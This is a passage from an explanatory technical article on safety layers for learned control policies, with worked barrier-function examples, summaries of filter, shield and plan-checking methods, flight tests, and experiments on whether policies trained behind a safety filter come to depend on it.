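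Singletary and colleagues avoid the jumps by blending the two commands. At each moment, their layer simulates the fallback manoeuvre from the current state. It takes h to be the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, including a check that the manoeuvre ends in a safe condition. The executed action is

(1 − λ) · proposed action + λ · fallback action, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a positive number that the designer picks. Far from the edge, λ is close to zero and the proposal passes almost unchanged. At the edge, where h is zero, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. For the car with h = 2 and β = 1, λ is 0.14, so a proposal of 3 m/s² becomes 3.27 m/s². The share of full braking then grows as h shrinks.

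This method also doesn't use the slope of h, which takes a lot of computation to find for complex machines. However, it slightly alters commands even when they already meet the barrier condition.

### Finding the nearest admissible action

Many newer layers look for the smallest change that makes the proposed action safe. For the car at 12 m with α = 1, the layer solves

minimise (b − 3)² subject to −10 + 2b + 2 ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 5

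where b is the braking to execute and 3 m/s² is the policy's proposal. The first constraint is the barrier condition, and it requires b to be at least 4. The squared difference grows as b moves away from 3, so the best permitted value is the smallest one, and the layer executes 4 m/s². It would leave a proposal of 4.5 m/s² unchanged.

The layer solves this problem again at every step. If the policy keeps proposing 3 m/s², the required braking rises gradually to about 4.4 m/s² and then drops as the car slows almost to a stop. Once 3 m/s² is enough, the layer no longer intervenes, and the car stops about 20 cm from the wall. This is close to the result with switching, but the car never has to brake at full force.

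With several controls and several barriers, the problem becomes

minimise ‖u − p‖² subject to a_j · u ≥ b_j for every barrier j

where p is the proposed action, u is the executed one, and the numbers a_j and b_j come from the model and the current state. Each barrier rules out all actions on one side of a flat boundary. Mathematicians call this a quadratic program, and standard software solves small ones quickly. Hobbs and colleagues see the main advantage over switching in the number of limits that one calculation can cover, since switching layers usually handle only one or a few at a time.

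A margin allows for errors in the model. If the car's model might overestimate dh/dt by up to 1 m/s, the layer requires −10 + 2b + 2 ≥ 1, and the minimum braking rises to 4.5 m/s².

Unlike a switching layer, this layer has no fallback controller that guarantees a solution. There may be no solution if the barriers contradict each other or require a stronger action than the machine can produce. Kushwaha and Biron therefore let the solver violate a barrier for a large penalty, so their layer always returns an action, though not always a safe one. They prove that, if the penalty is large enough, the solver violates a barrier only when no permitted action satisfies them all.

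*Safety Considerations in Deep Control Policies with Safety Barrier Certificates Under Uncertainty* (Hirshberg, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2020) applied this design to an already trained policy that used camera images to race a simulated drone through a series of gates. The safety layer computed the distance to the next gate for many positions in advance and looked it up during the flight. To allow for errors in the gate's estimated position, it treated every place where the gate might be as solid. With the safety layer, the drone had fewer unsafe encounters than with the policy alone and completed more of the course, especially on the harder tracks.

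Hirshberg and colleagues' drone also shows a limit to the argument for a separate safety layer. The layer did not need to analyse the racing policy, but it got the gate's position from another neural network, and the researchers assumed that this network's error stayed within a known bound. When a safety layer relies on a camera, its guarantee can depend partly on a large network.

For machines with finitely many states and actions, such as a character in a video game, there may be no useful way to define the "nearest" safe action. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that compute in advance which actions can never force a violation. Some shields replace an unsafe choice after the policy makes it, and others remove unsafe actions from the list before the policy chooses. The calculation must cover every reachable state, so it becomes too large for complicated environments.

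### Checking a whole plan

Hose and colleagues store a safe plan instead of relying on a fallback controller that can bring the machine to safety at any time. Their network proposes a plan, which is a sequence of actions. The plan is safe if it keeps every predicted state and action within the limits and ends in a terminal set, a small region around the target. Inside that region, a simple terminal controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

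The layer starts with one safe plan and then repeats these steps:

1. Measure the current state and ask the network for a new plan.
2. Simulate the new plan with the model, and check every limit and the final state.
3. If the new plan is safe and costs no more than the stored one, adopt it. Otherwise, keep the stored plan.
4. Execute the first action of the chosen plan.
5. Remove that action, add one action from the terminal controller at the end, and store the result as the next safe plan.

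Another induction proves that the machine stays within its limits. The stored plan is safe at the start by assumption. At each later step, the layer selects either a plan that has just passed the check or the stored one, so the selected plan is also safe. After its first action, the machine is in the state that the model predicted. From there, the remaining actions lead it safely into the terminal set, and the added action keeps it there. The new stored plan is therefore safe, and the same argument applies at the next step.

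The proof works for any network, including one that proposes random numbers. A bad network would only make the layer use its stored plan more often. But the proof needs an exact model of the machine, because otherwise the machine might not reach the predicted state.

The rule about cost brings the machine to its target. Let V be the predicted cost of the chosen plan and ℓ the cost of the step that the machine has just taken. Removing the first action from the plan removes ℓ. The added action has a cost of its own, but the designer chooses the terminal cost so that it falls by at least as much. A new plan can replace the stored one only if it costs no more, so

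V(next) ≤ V(now) − ℓ(now)

Because V can never be negative, the step costs cannot add up to more than its starting value. They therefore shrink to zero, and since the step cost is zero only at the target, the machine approaches the target.

The tolerance that Clement and colleagues added to this rule is at most 90% of the previous step's cost and never above a fixed cap. With it, the inequality becomes

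V(next) ≤ V(now) − 0.1 · ℓ(now)

The step costs can now add up to as much as ten times the starting value of V, but their total is still finite, so the machine still approaches the target. A constant tolerance would accept about as many plans in practice, but near the target it could exceed the tiny step costs, and the proof that the machine approaches the target would no longer hold. The change does not affect the proof of safety, which does not use the cost rule.

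In simulation, every run with Hose and colleagues' layer stayed within the limits. In one example, the quadcopter network's plans were safe for the first 0.6 seconds, and then the check began to reject them. The layer used the stored plan for three steps and avoided a wall that the drone hit when the network flew alone. Clement and colleagues simulated 36,000 episodes across their four tasks, with no violations.

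These layers are also fast, because they simulate a plan once instead of searching for the best one. Clement and colleagues measured less than half a millisecond per decision, including the network's running time. A conventional optimiser took 12 to 35 milliseconds on average.

The safety layer can keep the machine safe by using a stored plan, but the machine still needs the network to perform well. Clement and colleagues tested this by starting each task with a safe but poor plan. When the robot arm followed the stored plan without the network, it performed 71% worse than with repeated optimisation. With the network proposing improvements, it performed 5% worse.

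However, the small, analysable part is not always fully analysed. Clement and colleagues showed that the terminal controller meets the proof's requirements for the vehicle and the robot arm. For the quadcopter and a chain of connected masses, they checked this only at a dense sample of states, so those two guarantees remain conditional.

### Removing the layer or the penalty

Kushwaha and Biron's full method combines the safety layer with a training penalty for proposing actions that violate the tightened barrier condition. To test which part makes the machine safe, they trained new policies with one of the two removed. The table gives the percentage of unsafe episodes or, for Walker and HalfCheetah, the percentage of steps above the speed limit. The last column shows results for the ordinary SAC learner.

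| Task | Layer and penalty | Layer only | Penalty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole stabilization | 0 | 0 | 28 | 32 |
| CartPole tracking | 0 | 0 | 62 | 58 |
| Quadrotor 2D tracking | 0 | 0 | 38 | 39 |
| Walker | 2.4 | 3.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 98.1 |

Almost all the safety comes from the layer. It prevented every violation of a protected limit on the first three tasks, even without the penalty. The penalty alone made hardly any difference. The layer reduced reward only slightly on CartPole tracking, where the policies scored 135 with the layer alone and 141 with the penalty alone. The reduction was much larger on HalfCheetah, where speeding earns more reward. The policies there scored 2,790 with the layer alone and 9,454 with the penalty alone.

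The result shows what keeps this method safe, but it is weaker evidence against other training methods. Kushwaha and Biron used this penalty to guide learning with the layer in place, not to replace it. A direct penalty for broken limits made the CartPole tracking policies far safer without any layer. The policies in the "layer only" column also lost some reward whenever the layer corrected them, so their training also favored safer actions.

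### Why some knowledge of the machine is unavoidable

A safety layer needs a model, and it would be convenient if it could do without one. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove that this is impossible if the layer has seen only a single sample of an unknown system. They describe the machine by

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f is the drift, meaning how the state changes on its own, and g(x)u is the effect of the action u. The controller knows g and the barrier function but not f, and it has observed only the current state.

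The proof places the machine exactly on the edge of the safe set and lets the controller choose any action u. It then constructs a drift that defeats that choice:

f(x) = −∇h(x) − g(x)u

Here ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest. The action's effect cancels out, so the state moves in the direction −∇h, h falls at a rate of ‖∇h‖², and the machine leaves the safe set at once. Without information about the drift, the controller cannot rule this case out. The same construction works against every other action, so neither stronger brakes nor a better algorithm would help.

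The theorem applies equally to a trained policy without a safety layer, so it supports neither side. It shows that any guarantee must rely on something besides the current state, such as a model, earlier data or a limit on how the machine can behave.

Ray and colleagues also prove that, under further assumptions, a controller can keep the system safe using an arbitrarily short history. If the controller knows its last action and how the state was changing just before now, that measured change already includes the unknown drift. The controller then only has to work out how a different action would alter that change.

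In the simplest test, the state x has to stay between −0.2 and 0.2, and the true system is dx/dt = 1.5x + u. The policy proposes u = −x, which lets x drift outwards. Near the upper limit, the controller measures x rising at about 0.1 per second. It can turn x back by lowering u by more than 0.1, without using the coefficient 1.5. Starting from 0.1999, this method kept x within the limits from the beginning, while the other adaptive methods in the test were still collecting data.

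The further assumptions are demanding. The controller must have information on which directions its actions push the state and roughly how strongly, and it must be able to act as forcefully as necessary. The theorem also requires at least as many independent controls as state variables. The braking car does not qualify because it has one control and two state variables. The turning vehicle that Ray and colleagues simulated has one control and four state variables, so it does not qualify either, although their method kept it safe.

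### Tests on real aircraft and spacecraft

In the clearest flight test of a barrier-based layer, a human took the place of the learned policy. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues installed their blending layer on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing autonomous flight, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The layer's fallback manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Over five flights, the team tested limits on altitude, position and g-force, alone and in combination.

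The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the layer kept the aircraft between them. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points. When the pilot demanded too much g-force, the layer kept its command within the limit, but the measured force exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond.

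A pilot who is trying to break the limits is a good stand-in for a badly trained policy, since the layer is supposed to work whatever the source of the commands. The layer's model treated the jet as a single point and ignored the wind, but it was still accurate enough for these tests. However, there were only 14 test points. Even if they had been a random sample of flying conditions, 14 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%.

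The best official account of a learned controller comes from a test in orbit. Hobbs and colleagues, a team led by the Aerospace Corporation with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, flew a network trained by reinforcement learning on a small satellite. The network set the direction in which the satellite should point. It had to keep a sensor aimed in a given direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

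Before the flight, the team ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, ten tests with the satellite's processor connected to a simulator, and eight tests that also included its control hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands. In orbit, the Sun moved close to the target direction, and the network turned the sensor away in time to keep it the required 45 degrees from the Sun.

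A separate statistical monitor tracked the network's internal activity to predict when the network would stop meeting its requirements. Its forecast began to worsen about six minutes before the satellite stopped pointing close enough to the target. The monitor could warn of a failure but did not correct any action.

Hobbs and colleagues also recommend a safety layer that can correct actions, and they explain how its place in the control system limits what it can do. The network chooses directions, and other software turns them into motor commands. A layer at the network's level can change the requested direction or switch to another controller, but it cannot directly limit the motors' torque. The team left the results for its own safety layer to a later paper, so the published flight data show that a learned controller stayed within a limit in orbit, but not how often a safety layer had to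 correct it.

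## Why trained policies go on proposing unsafe actions

A safety layer is useful because training does not remove every unsafe proposal. Training comes close on some tasks, but on others unsafe proposals persist. Part of the reason is the training objective, which may allow some violations or penalize them too lightly. The other part is the network, which only approximates the behaviour that is optimal under that objective and is least accurate in states it rarely met in training.

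### A budget that the best policy spends

A budget caps only a policy's average cost, so Kushwaha and Biron's cart-pole policies could stay within budget and still break limits in some episodes.

A better learning algorithm would not necessarily help. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the budget, the best policy within the budget uses all of it.

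The proof is by contradiction. If the best permitted policy left some of the budget unused, one could run it in most episodes and an unrestricted, higher-reward policy in a few. Average reward and average cost are weighted averages over the two policies, so the mixture would have a higher average reward, and it would stay within the budget if the share of unrestricted episodes were small enough. So the original policy could not have been the best permitted one.

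Suppose one policy violates the barrier on 0.4% of steps and earns a reward of 204, while an unrestricted policy violates it on 12% and earns 212. If violations are allowed on up to 1% of steps, the unrestricted policy can run in 5% of episodes and the safer one in the rest. This mixture violates the barrier on 0.98% of steps and earns 204.4. A learner that optimized perfectly would choose the mixture for a gain of only 0.4, and one episode in twenty would then be as unsafe as with no safety training.

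In practice, training often stops short of this optimum. Fan and colleagues say that standard methods often leave part of the budget unused. Kushwaha and Biron's results are consistent with this, since their budget-trained policies violated on at most 0.3% of steps in the cart-pole and quadrotor tasks. Fan and colleagues treat the unused part as lost reward, and their algorithm deliberately increases a policy's violations when it is under budget, which turns the permitted number into a target. Only a budget of zero removes the incentive to violate, and the usual rule for adjusting the penalty on violations works badly at zero.

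### No single penalty weight fits every task

A fixed penalty sets no limit on violations, but it deters a violation only if it is larger than the reward gained from it, and that reward differs between tasks. Kushwaha and Biron tested different penalty weights on eight tasks. The results for CartPole tracking, 3D quadrotor tracking and Walker appear above, and this table gives the other five. Each cell shows the total reward and the percentage of unsafe episodes or, for HalfCheetah, the percentage of steps with a violation.

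| Task | Weight × 0.1 | Original weight | Weight × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole stabilization | 138 / 26 | 118 / 6 | 135 / 0 |
| Quadrotor 2D stabilization | 218 / 0 | 215 / 0 | 121 / 0 |
| Quadrotor 2D tracking | 217 / 0 | 209 / 0 | 116 / 1 |
| Quadrotor 3D stabilization | 219 / 0 | 214 / 0 | 107 / 3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,952 / 0.0 | 2,751 / 0.0 | 2,457 / 0.0 |

With a tenth of the original penalty weight, the cart-pole policies were unsafe in 26% of stabilization episodes and 56% of tracking episodes, while all other policies stayed safe. With ten times the original weight, the cart-pole policies were safe, but reward on the four quadrotor tasks fell by 44% to 61%, and a few unsafe episodes appeared on two of those tasks that had none before.

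A heavy penalty probably reduces reward because policies explore at random during training. Near a limit, a random variation causes a violation with some probability q, so the expected penalty there is w · q, where w is the penalty weight. If w is ten times larger, q must be ten times smaller to keep the expected penalty the same, so the policy has to stay further from the limit. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large weights can make the training signal noisier, which also leads to overly cautious behaviour.

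The shape of the penalty also affects how often a trained policy violates the constraint. Suppose a policy gains r in reward for each extra percentage point of violating steps, and the trainer subtracts ρ(c − d)² when the percentage c exceeds the budget d. More violations increase the penalized reward until r = 2ρ(c − d), so the best policy exceeds the budget by r/(2ρ), which is above zero for any finite weight ρ. A linear penalty of ρ(c − d) removes this excess once ρ is greater than r, but nobody knows r before training.

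Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar trade-off in a larger test, with ten policies per method and 1,000 episodes per policy. In one task, a simulated vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the lane's centre while following a path that swung 2.5 m to either side of the centre. With a low penalty, only 1.8% of episodes were safe, and the worst violation was 8.1 m. With a high penalty, every episode was safe, but the typical sideways distance from the path was 1.11 m. Policies with a safety layer were also safe in every episode, and their typical distance was 0.53 m, so the high penalty had kept the vehicle much further from the path than safety required.

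### The best reward often lies at the limit

In HalfCheetah, the robot earns reward for speed and has a speed limit, so the best permitted speed is the limit itself. On this task, Kushwaha and Biron's policies with a safety layer were near the edge of the barrier condition on 99% of steps. On 3D quadrotor tracking, where the limit is a minimum altitude, the share was 0.0%. A given error in the action is therefore far more likely to cause a violation in HalfCheetah than in quadrotor tracking.

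This difficulty arises even in simple systems. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) studied tasks with only two to four state variables. In one, the policy earns reward for swinging a rod as far as possible without reaching 90 degrees. Earlier methods needed hundreds of violations during training to earn a decent reward on these tasks. Luo and Ma found that avoiding violations entirely was especially hard when high reward required going near the safety boundary.

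Reward also doesn't show when a policy has become unsafe. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) calls a policy "tempting" if it earns more than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy must be unsafe, because no safe policy can earn more than the best one. Kushwaha and Biron saw a milder version of this in the task of circling inside a square, where the less safe policies earned more reward, partly from their unsafe episodes. Policies trained with a budget earned 41 and were unsafe in 11% of episodes, those trained with a fixed penalty earned 38 and were unsafe in 3%, and those with a safety layer earned 35 and were never unsafe.

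Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) point out in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that training can become unstable close to a limit. Their method gives the policy an incentive to stay within the limit before reaching it, and applies a penalty that grows gradually.

### How much error is harmless

Suppose a network imitates a safe controller, and its action never differs from the controller's by more than ε. Let B be the value of the barrier condition, dh/dt + αh, at a given action. In the usual models, B changes in proportion to the action. If s is the change in B per unit of action, then

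B(network's action) ≥ B(controller's action) − |s| · ε

The error is therefore harmless if the imitated controller meets the barrier condition with at least |s| · ε to spare in every state. If it has less to spare in some state, an error of size ε in the wrong direction breaks the condition there. With several controls, s is a vector and |s| is its length.

For the car 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, each extra 1 m/s² of braking raises B by 2, so if the network's braking can be wrong by 0.2 m/s², B can be wrong by 0.4. Braking at 4 m/s² would meet the condition exactly, so the controller that the network imitates must brake at 4.2 m/s² or more to allow for this error.

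With α = 1, B equals h at full braking, so no controller can keep this margin of 0.4 when h is below 0.4. The designer has to shrink the safe set, for instance by calculating h as if the brakes could deliver only 4.8 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car must then stay at least 10.42 m from the wall instead of 10 m.

The same calculation shows a danger in imitating a controller whose safety layer makes the smallest possible correction. Whenever that layer intervenes, its action meets the condition with no margin, so B is zero. If the network's errors are equally likely in both directions, about half of its copies of those actions will violate the condition.

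A small average error is not enough, because the limit ε has to hold in every state. With a tolerance of 0.2 m/s², a policy with an average error of 0.01 m/s² could still be off by 1 m/s² in 1% of states, or by just over 0.2 m/s² in almost 5%. The average also depends on how often each state appears in the training data, and dangerous states may hardly appear there.

Hose and colleagues tried to provide a margin for error by training their quadcopter network to imitate a controller designed to keep its plans safe even if every action was off by up to 0.005. They prove that the network's plan is safe in any state where its error stays within this tolerance. Since 28% of its plans in sampled states were faulty, the error must have exceeded the tolerance in at least 28% of those states. Hose and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the error within such a limit can be hard for large systems.

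*End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Yue and Ames, 2022) sets out what training would have to achieve to limit a network's error near the edge of the safe set. Every point on the edge must have a training example within some distance r, the network's error at those examples must be at most M, and its action must change by at most L per unit of distance between states. The error near the edge is then at most about M + L · r.

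The theorem also bounds how far the system can leave the safe set when the margin is too small. If the network's action misses the barrier condition by at most δ, then h does not fall below −δ/α, provided the same error bound holds slightly outside the safe set. A small error therefore leads to a small excursion, which may be acceptable if the boundary is a lane marking but not if it is a wall.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

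Examples that dense take a lot of computation to produce. Hose and colleagues trained the quadcopter network on 9.6 million examples, which took about 4,100 processor-core hours to compute. With ten state variables, that many examples amount to roughly five values per variable. Halving the spacing between examples would multiply their number by 2^10, or 1,024, to almost ten billion.

Most training sets follow a good controller's paths, so they contain few examples of dangerous situations. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, expect a network fitted to safe trajectories to be safe only near those trajectories. The network's errors can carry the machine away from them, to states where the network has had less training and makes larger errors.

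Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast this can get worse. Suppose the network chooses a wrong action in a share ε of the states that the expert visits. In an episode of T steps, the chance that it ever leaves the expert's path is at most T · ε. In the worst case it never recovers, so one mistake can spoil up to T steps. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

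T · (T · ε) = T²ε

With an error rate of ε = 0.1% per step and an episode of T = 250 steps, a network that recovers at once makes 0.25 mistakes per episode on average, while one that never recovers spends about 29 steps in error. The bound, εT², is 62.5 and quadruples when the episode length doubles.

A year with two papers on the problem also brought the best-known remedy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let the network's own mistakes determine which examples to collect:

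1. Train a network on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the network and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain on everything and return to step 2.

The expected extra cost is then at most about u · T · ε, where ε is the error on states that the network itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 5, the bound in the example above falls from 62.5 to 1.25.

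But if a wrong action puts a car into an inevitable collision state, even the expert cannot recover. Then u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. Collecting the data also requires running a partly trained policy, which is easy in simulation but risky on a real machine.

These bounds treat an action as either right or wrong, which suits discrete choices such as board game moves better than continuous ones such as steering angles. A network that outputs a continuous number almost never matches the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that error can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even if the machine is stable without any control. This holds for any method that learns only from expert data and produces a smooth, deterministic policy.

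The proof uses two possible machines, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations do not show which machine the network will control. A policy that does nothing would keep both machines stable, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the demonstrations well therefore destabilises one of the machines, and small errors grow on that machine.

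In a simulation of such a system, plain imitation drifted far off course. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random start, did better, and executing four or eight planned actions at a time helped further. In the long run, though, every learned policy did worse than sending no commands. Simchowitz and colleagues built this system to be hard, so the result does not show how fast errors grow on ordinary robots. They also prove that plain imitation works well if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, executing several actions at a time and collecting more varied data.

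However, straying from the expert's path is not always unsafe. Cosner and colleagues point out that a machine has to cross the edge of the safe set before it can break a limit. If the network is accurate enough near the edge, errors can accumulate elsewhere without causing a violation. Extra examples near the edge therefore improve safety more than a closer match to the expert in the middle of the safe set.

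A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns from states that it reaches itself, but many reinforcement learning methods learn what is unsafe only by trying unsafe actions. Even on a simple inverted pendulum, the methods of this kind that Luo and Ma compared needed at least 80 unsafe runs. As a policy improves, it also reaches dangerous states less often, so it gets less practice in the states where a mistake matters most.

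### The same training can produce safe and unsafe policies

Training starts from random network weights and explores at random, so repeating it with a different random seed produces a different policy. Kushwaha and Biron's budget-trained policies for CartPole tracking were unsafe in 9.6% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 13.8 percentage points across the five seeds. They trained five such policies for each of two CartPole tasks, and four of the ten failed the test for a risk below 5%.

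Developers cannot tell from reward which policies are unsafe. On CartPole tracking, the total reward of the same five policies averaged 137, with a standard deviation of only 2, so a developer who kept the policy with the highest reward could easily keep an unsafe one.

Yun and colleagues found even larger differences across ten seeds. Their budget-trained policies for the lane-keeping task were safe in 30% of episodes overall. The 95% confidence interval for a typical policy, calculated from the middle half of the seeds, ran from 0% to 67%. In a second task, where a quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling, the interval ran from 19% to 100%.

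A few good seeds are therefore weak evidence about a training method. If five out of five policies are safe, the exact binomial test shows with 95% confidence only that the method produces unsafe policies less than 45% of the time. The developer has to test the policy that will run on the machine.

### Zero in a sample and zero by construction

None of these causes makes violations inevitable. In Kushwaha and Biron's main comparison, the policies trained with a fixed penalty had no unsafe episodes on the four quadrotor tasks, and the budget-trained ones had only two. Kushwaha and Biron later ran each of the 20 penalised quadrotor policies for another 200 episodes without a safety layer, and none of the 4,000 episodes was unsafe.

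Some of these results reflect easy tasks, since even ordinary SAC was always safe on 2D stabilization. But it was unsafe in 39% of episodes on 2D tracking, so the penalty made a difference there. These counts again leave out unsafe proposals that the policies recovered from.

If a policy completes 200 episodes safely, we can be 95% confident that its risk of an unsafe episode is below about 1.5%. With 4,000 safe episodes across the 20 policies, we can be equally confident that their average risk is below 0.075%. These bounds apply only if the machine stays the same. When the quadrotor was 5% heavier, most of these policies' episodes on the 3D tasks were unsafe.

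In Yun and colleagues' quadrotor task, a smaller test could easily have missed a small risk. With a high penalty, 99.9% of 10,000 episodes were safe, and the worst violation was 4 mm. If they had run 50 episodes per policy instead of 1,000, and the failures were spread evenly, there would have been a 61% chance of seeing no failures.

Yun and colleagues' method also had no unsafe episodes on either task, but for a different reason. Its safety layer replaces each proposal with the nearest action from which the system can still return safely to a small region proven safe. Their proof covers any policy behind the layer, so the absence of unsafe episodes follows from the design and doesn't show how safe the proposals are. When they removed the layer from the trained quadrotor policies, no episode was safe.

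Running more test episodes can lower the upper bound on a trained policy's risk, but never to zero. The safety layer's guarantee applies to any number of episodes, provided its assumptions hold.

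## Whether training behind a safety layer makes the policy depend on it

When a safety layer runs during training as well as afterwards, it prevents most of the harm that a learning policy would cause and reduces the time lost to crashes. But it also hides the results of the policy's mistakes. If the policy proposes no braking 12 m from the wall, the layer brakes at 4 m/s², the car stays safe, and the policy receives the reward for a safe step. Nothing in the training data shows that the proposal would have caused a crash.

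Critics worry that a policy trained behind a safety layer never learns to be safe on its own. Defenders reply that the policy and the layer form one controller, so only the pair has to be safe. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) accepts that a policy may grow dependent on its layer, but sees no problem as long as the layer stays on after training.

Hamilton and colleagues call a policy dependent if it needs the safety layer to behave safely and successfully. To test for this, an evaluator freezes the policy, runs it with the layer on and then off, and looks for a large fall in safety or success. This test shows whether the policy needs the layer, but not whether training behind the layer created the need. The same learner trained without a layer might be just as unsafe alone, so the evaluator must also test that policy to find the cause.

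### The 2022 experiments

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies with two learning algorithms, four kinds of safety layer and several ways of connecting the layer to the learner, using ten random seeds. The policies had to balance a pendulum or dock one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. The safety layer enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer, from about 0.5 m/s at 150 m.

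The table shows the share of successful episodes for policies trained with PPO and a layer that switches to a fallback controller. In half of the rows, the policy lost some reward whenever the layer intervened during training.

| Task | Interventions punished | Success, layer on | Success, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | no | 0.92 | 0.34 |
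| 2D docking | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | no | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In 2D docking, the success rate fell from 0.92 to 0.34 when the safety layer was turned off. Penalizing interventions during training reduced the drop but did not prevent it. In 3D docking, the success rate of policies trained with the penalty did not fall. The 3D policies trained without it succeeded in only half of their episodes even with the layer on, so their main problem was the task itself.

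In the docking tasks, the punishment was only 0.001 for each step on which the layer intervened. An episode lasted at most 1,000 steps, so a policy that needed intervention at every step lost no more reward than it gained by docking once. Hamilton and colleagues did not test larger punishments.

They conclude that policies "sometimes" become dependent on the safety layer. They attribute the difference to the random seed, and cite the wide spread of the results as evidence that only some policies in a group became dependent. For the success rates, that evidence is weak, because a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 0.34 always has the standard deviation they report, 0.47. It would be the same whether all ten policies succeeded about a third of the time or a few nearly always succeeded and the rest almost never did.

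Dependence was also more common with PPO, which learns only from its current policy's actions, than with SAC, which reuses older data. In tests with the layer off, the most consistent policies were those trained without a layer and with a penalty for breaking limits. If a machine will run without its layer, this result favours leaving the layer out of training, at least where crashes during training do no harm.

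### What newer policies do without their layer

Kushwaha and Biron ran each policy they had trained with a safety layer for 200 episodes with the layer and 200 without it. The table gives the percentage of unsafe episodes. The "never" columns, taken from the main comparison, show the same algorithms trained and run without a layer. The "never" cells for the last two tasks are empty because Kushwaha and Biron reported violating steps instead of unsafe episodes for those tasks in the main comparison.

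| Task | SAC, on | SAC, off | SAC, never | PPO, on | PPO, off | PPO, never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole stabilization | 0.0 | 29.5 | 32.4 | 0.1 | 35.2 | 27.6 |
| CartPole tracking | 0.0 | 15.3 | 58.0 | 0.2 | 54.4 | 74.4 |
| Quadrotor 2D stabilization | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor 2D tracking | 0.4 | 2.1 | 39.2 | 7.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| Quadrotor 3D stabilization | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 24.2 | 10.4 |
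| Quadrotor 3D tracking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Walker | 79.7 | 80.0 | – | 93.9 | 93.7 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 28.0 | 83.6 | – | 21.6 | 40.9 | – |

The SAC policies for the quadrotors hardly needed the layer, since without it they were unsafe in at most 2.1% of episodes on any task. The Walker policies were unsafe in 80% of episodes without the layer and 79.7% with it. Switching it off changed little because, at its original margin, the layer did not keep most Walker episodes under the speed limit. Removing the layer clearly reduced safety on the cart-pole tasks and HalfCheetah, and for PPO on two of the quadrotor tasks.

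On CartPole stabilization, SAC policies trained behind the layer were unsafe in 29.5% of episodes without it, compared with 32.4% for policies that had never had a layer (the "never" columns). On CartPole tracking, the layer-trained policies were much safer without the layer than those that had never had one. So these policies needed the layer, but training behind it had not made them worse. The main exception is PPO on 3D quadrotor stabilization, where the layer-trained policies were unsafe in 24.2% of episodes without the layer, compared with 10.4% for policies that had never had one. Five policies per group are too few to be sure of the reason.

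If the policy has to run alone, a direct penalty for broken limits produced safer cart-pole policies than training behind the layer.

Other methods give more extreme results. Yun and colleagues' quadrotor policies were never safe once the layer was removed. In the CBF-RL experiments, policies trained with only a filter did worse without it than policies with no safety training. This is the best evidence that training behind a layer can itself make a policy worse.

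In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) penalized every override in the reward, and their SAC policies ended with an override rate of 0% on a pendulum, a cart-pole and two simulated quadrotors. They report this as an intervention rate, but it is also evidence about dependence, because a policy whose actions are never changed during an episode would have behaved identically without the layer. The result covers only the starting states and conditions they tested.

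### Many proposals, one result

The learning algorithm explains how a policy can keep proposing unsafe actions behind a safety layer. SAC and similar methods train a policy network and a critic network. The critic estimates how much future reward will follow if the policy proposes a given action in a given state, and the policy shifts towards proposals with higher estimates.

For the car 12 m from the wall, the layer turns a proposal p into the executed braking

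e = max(p, 4)

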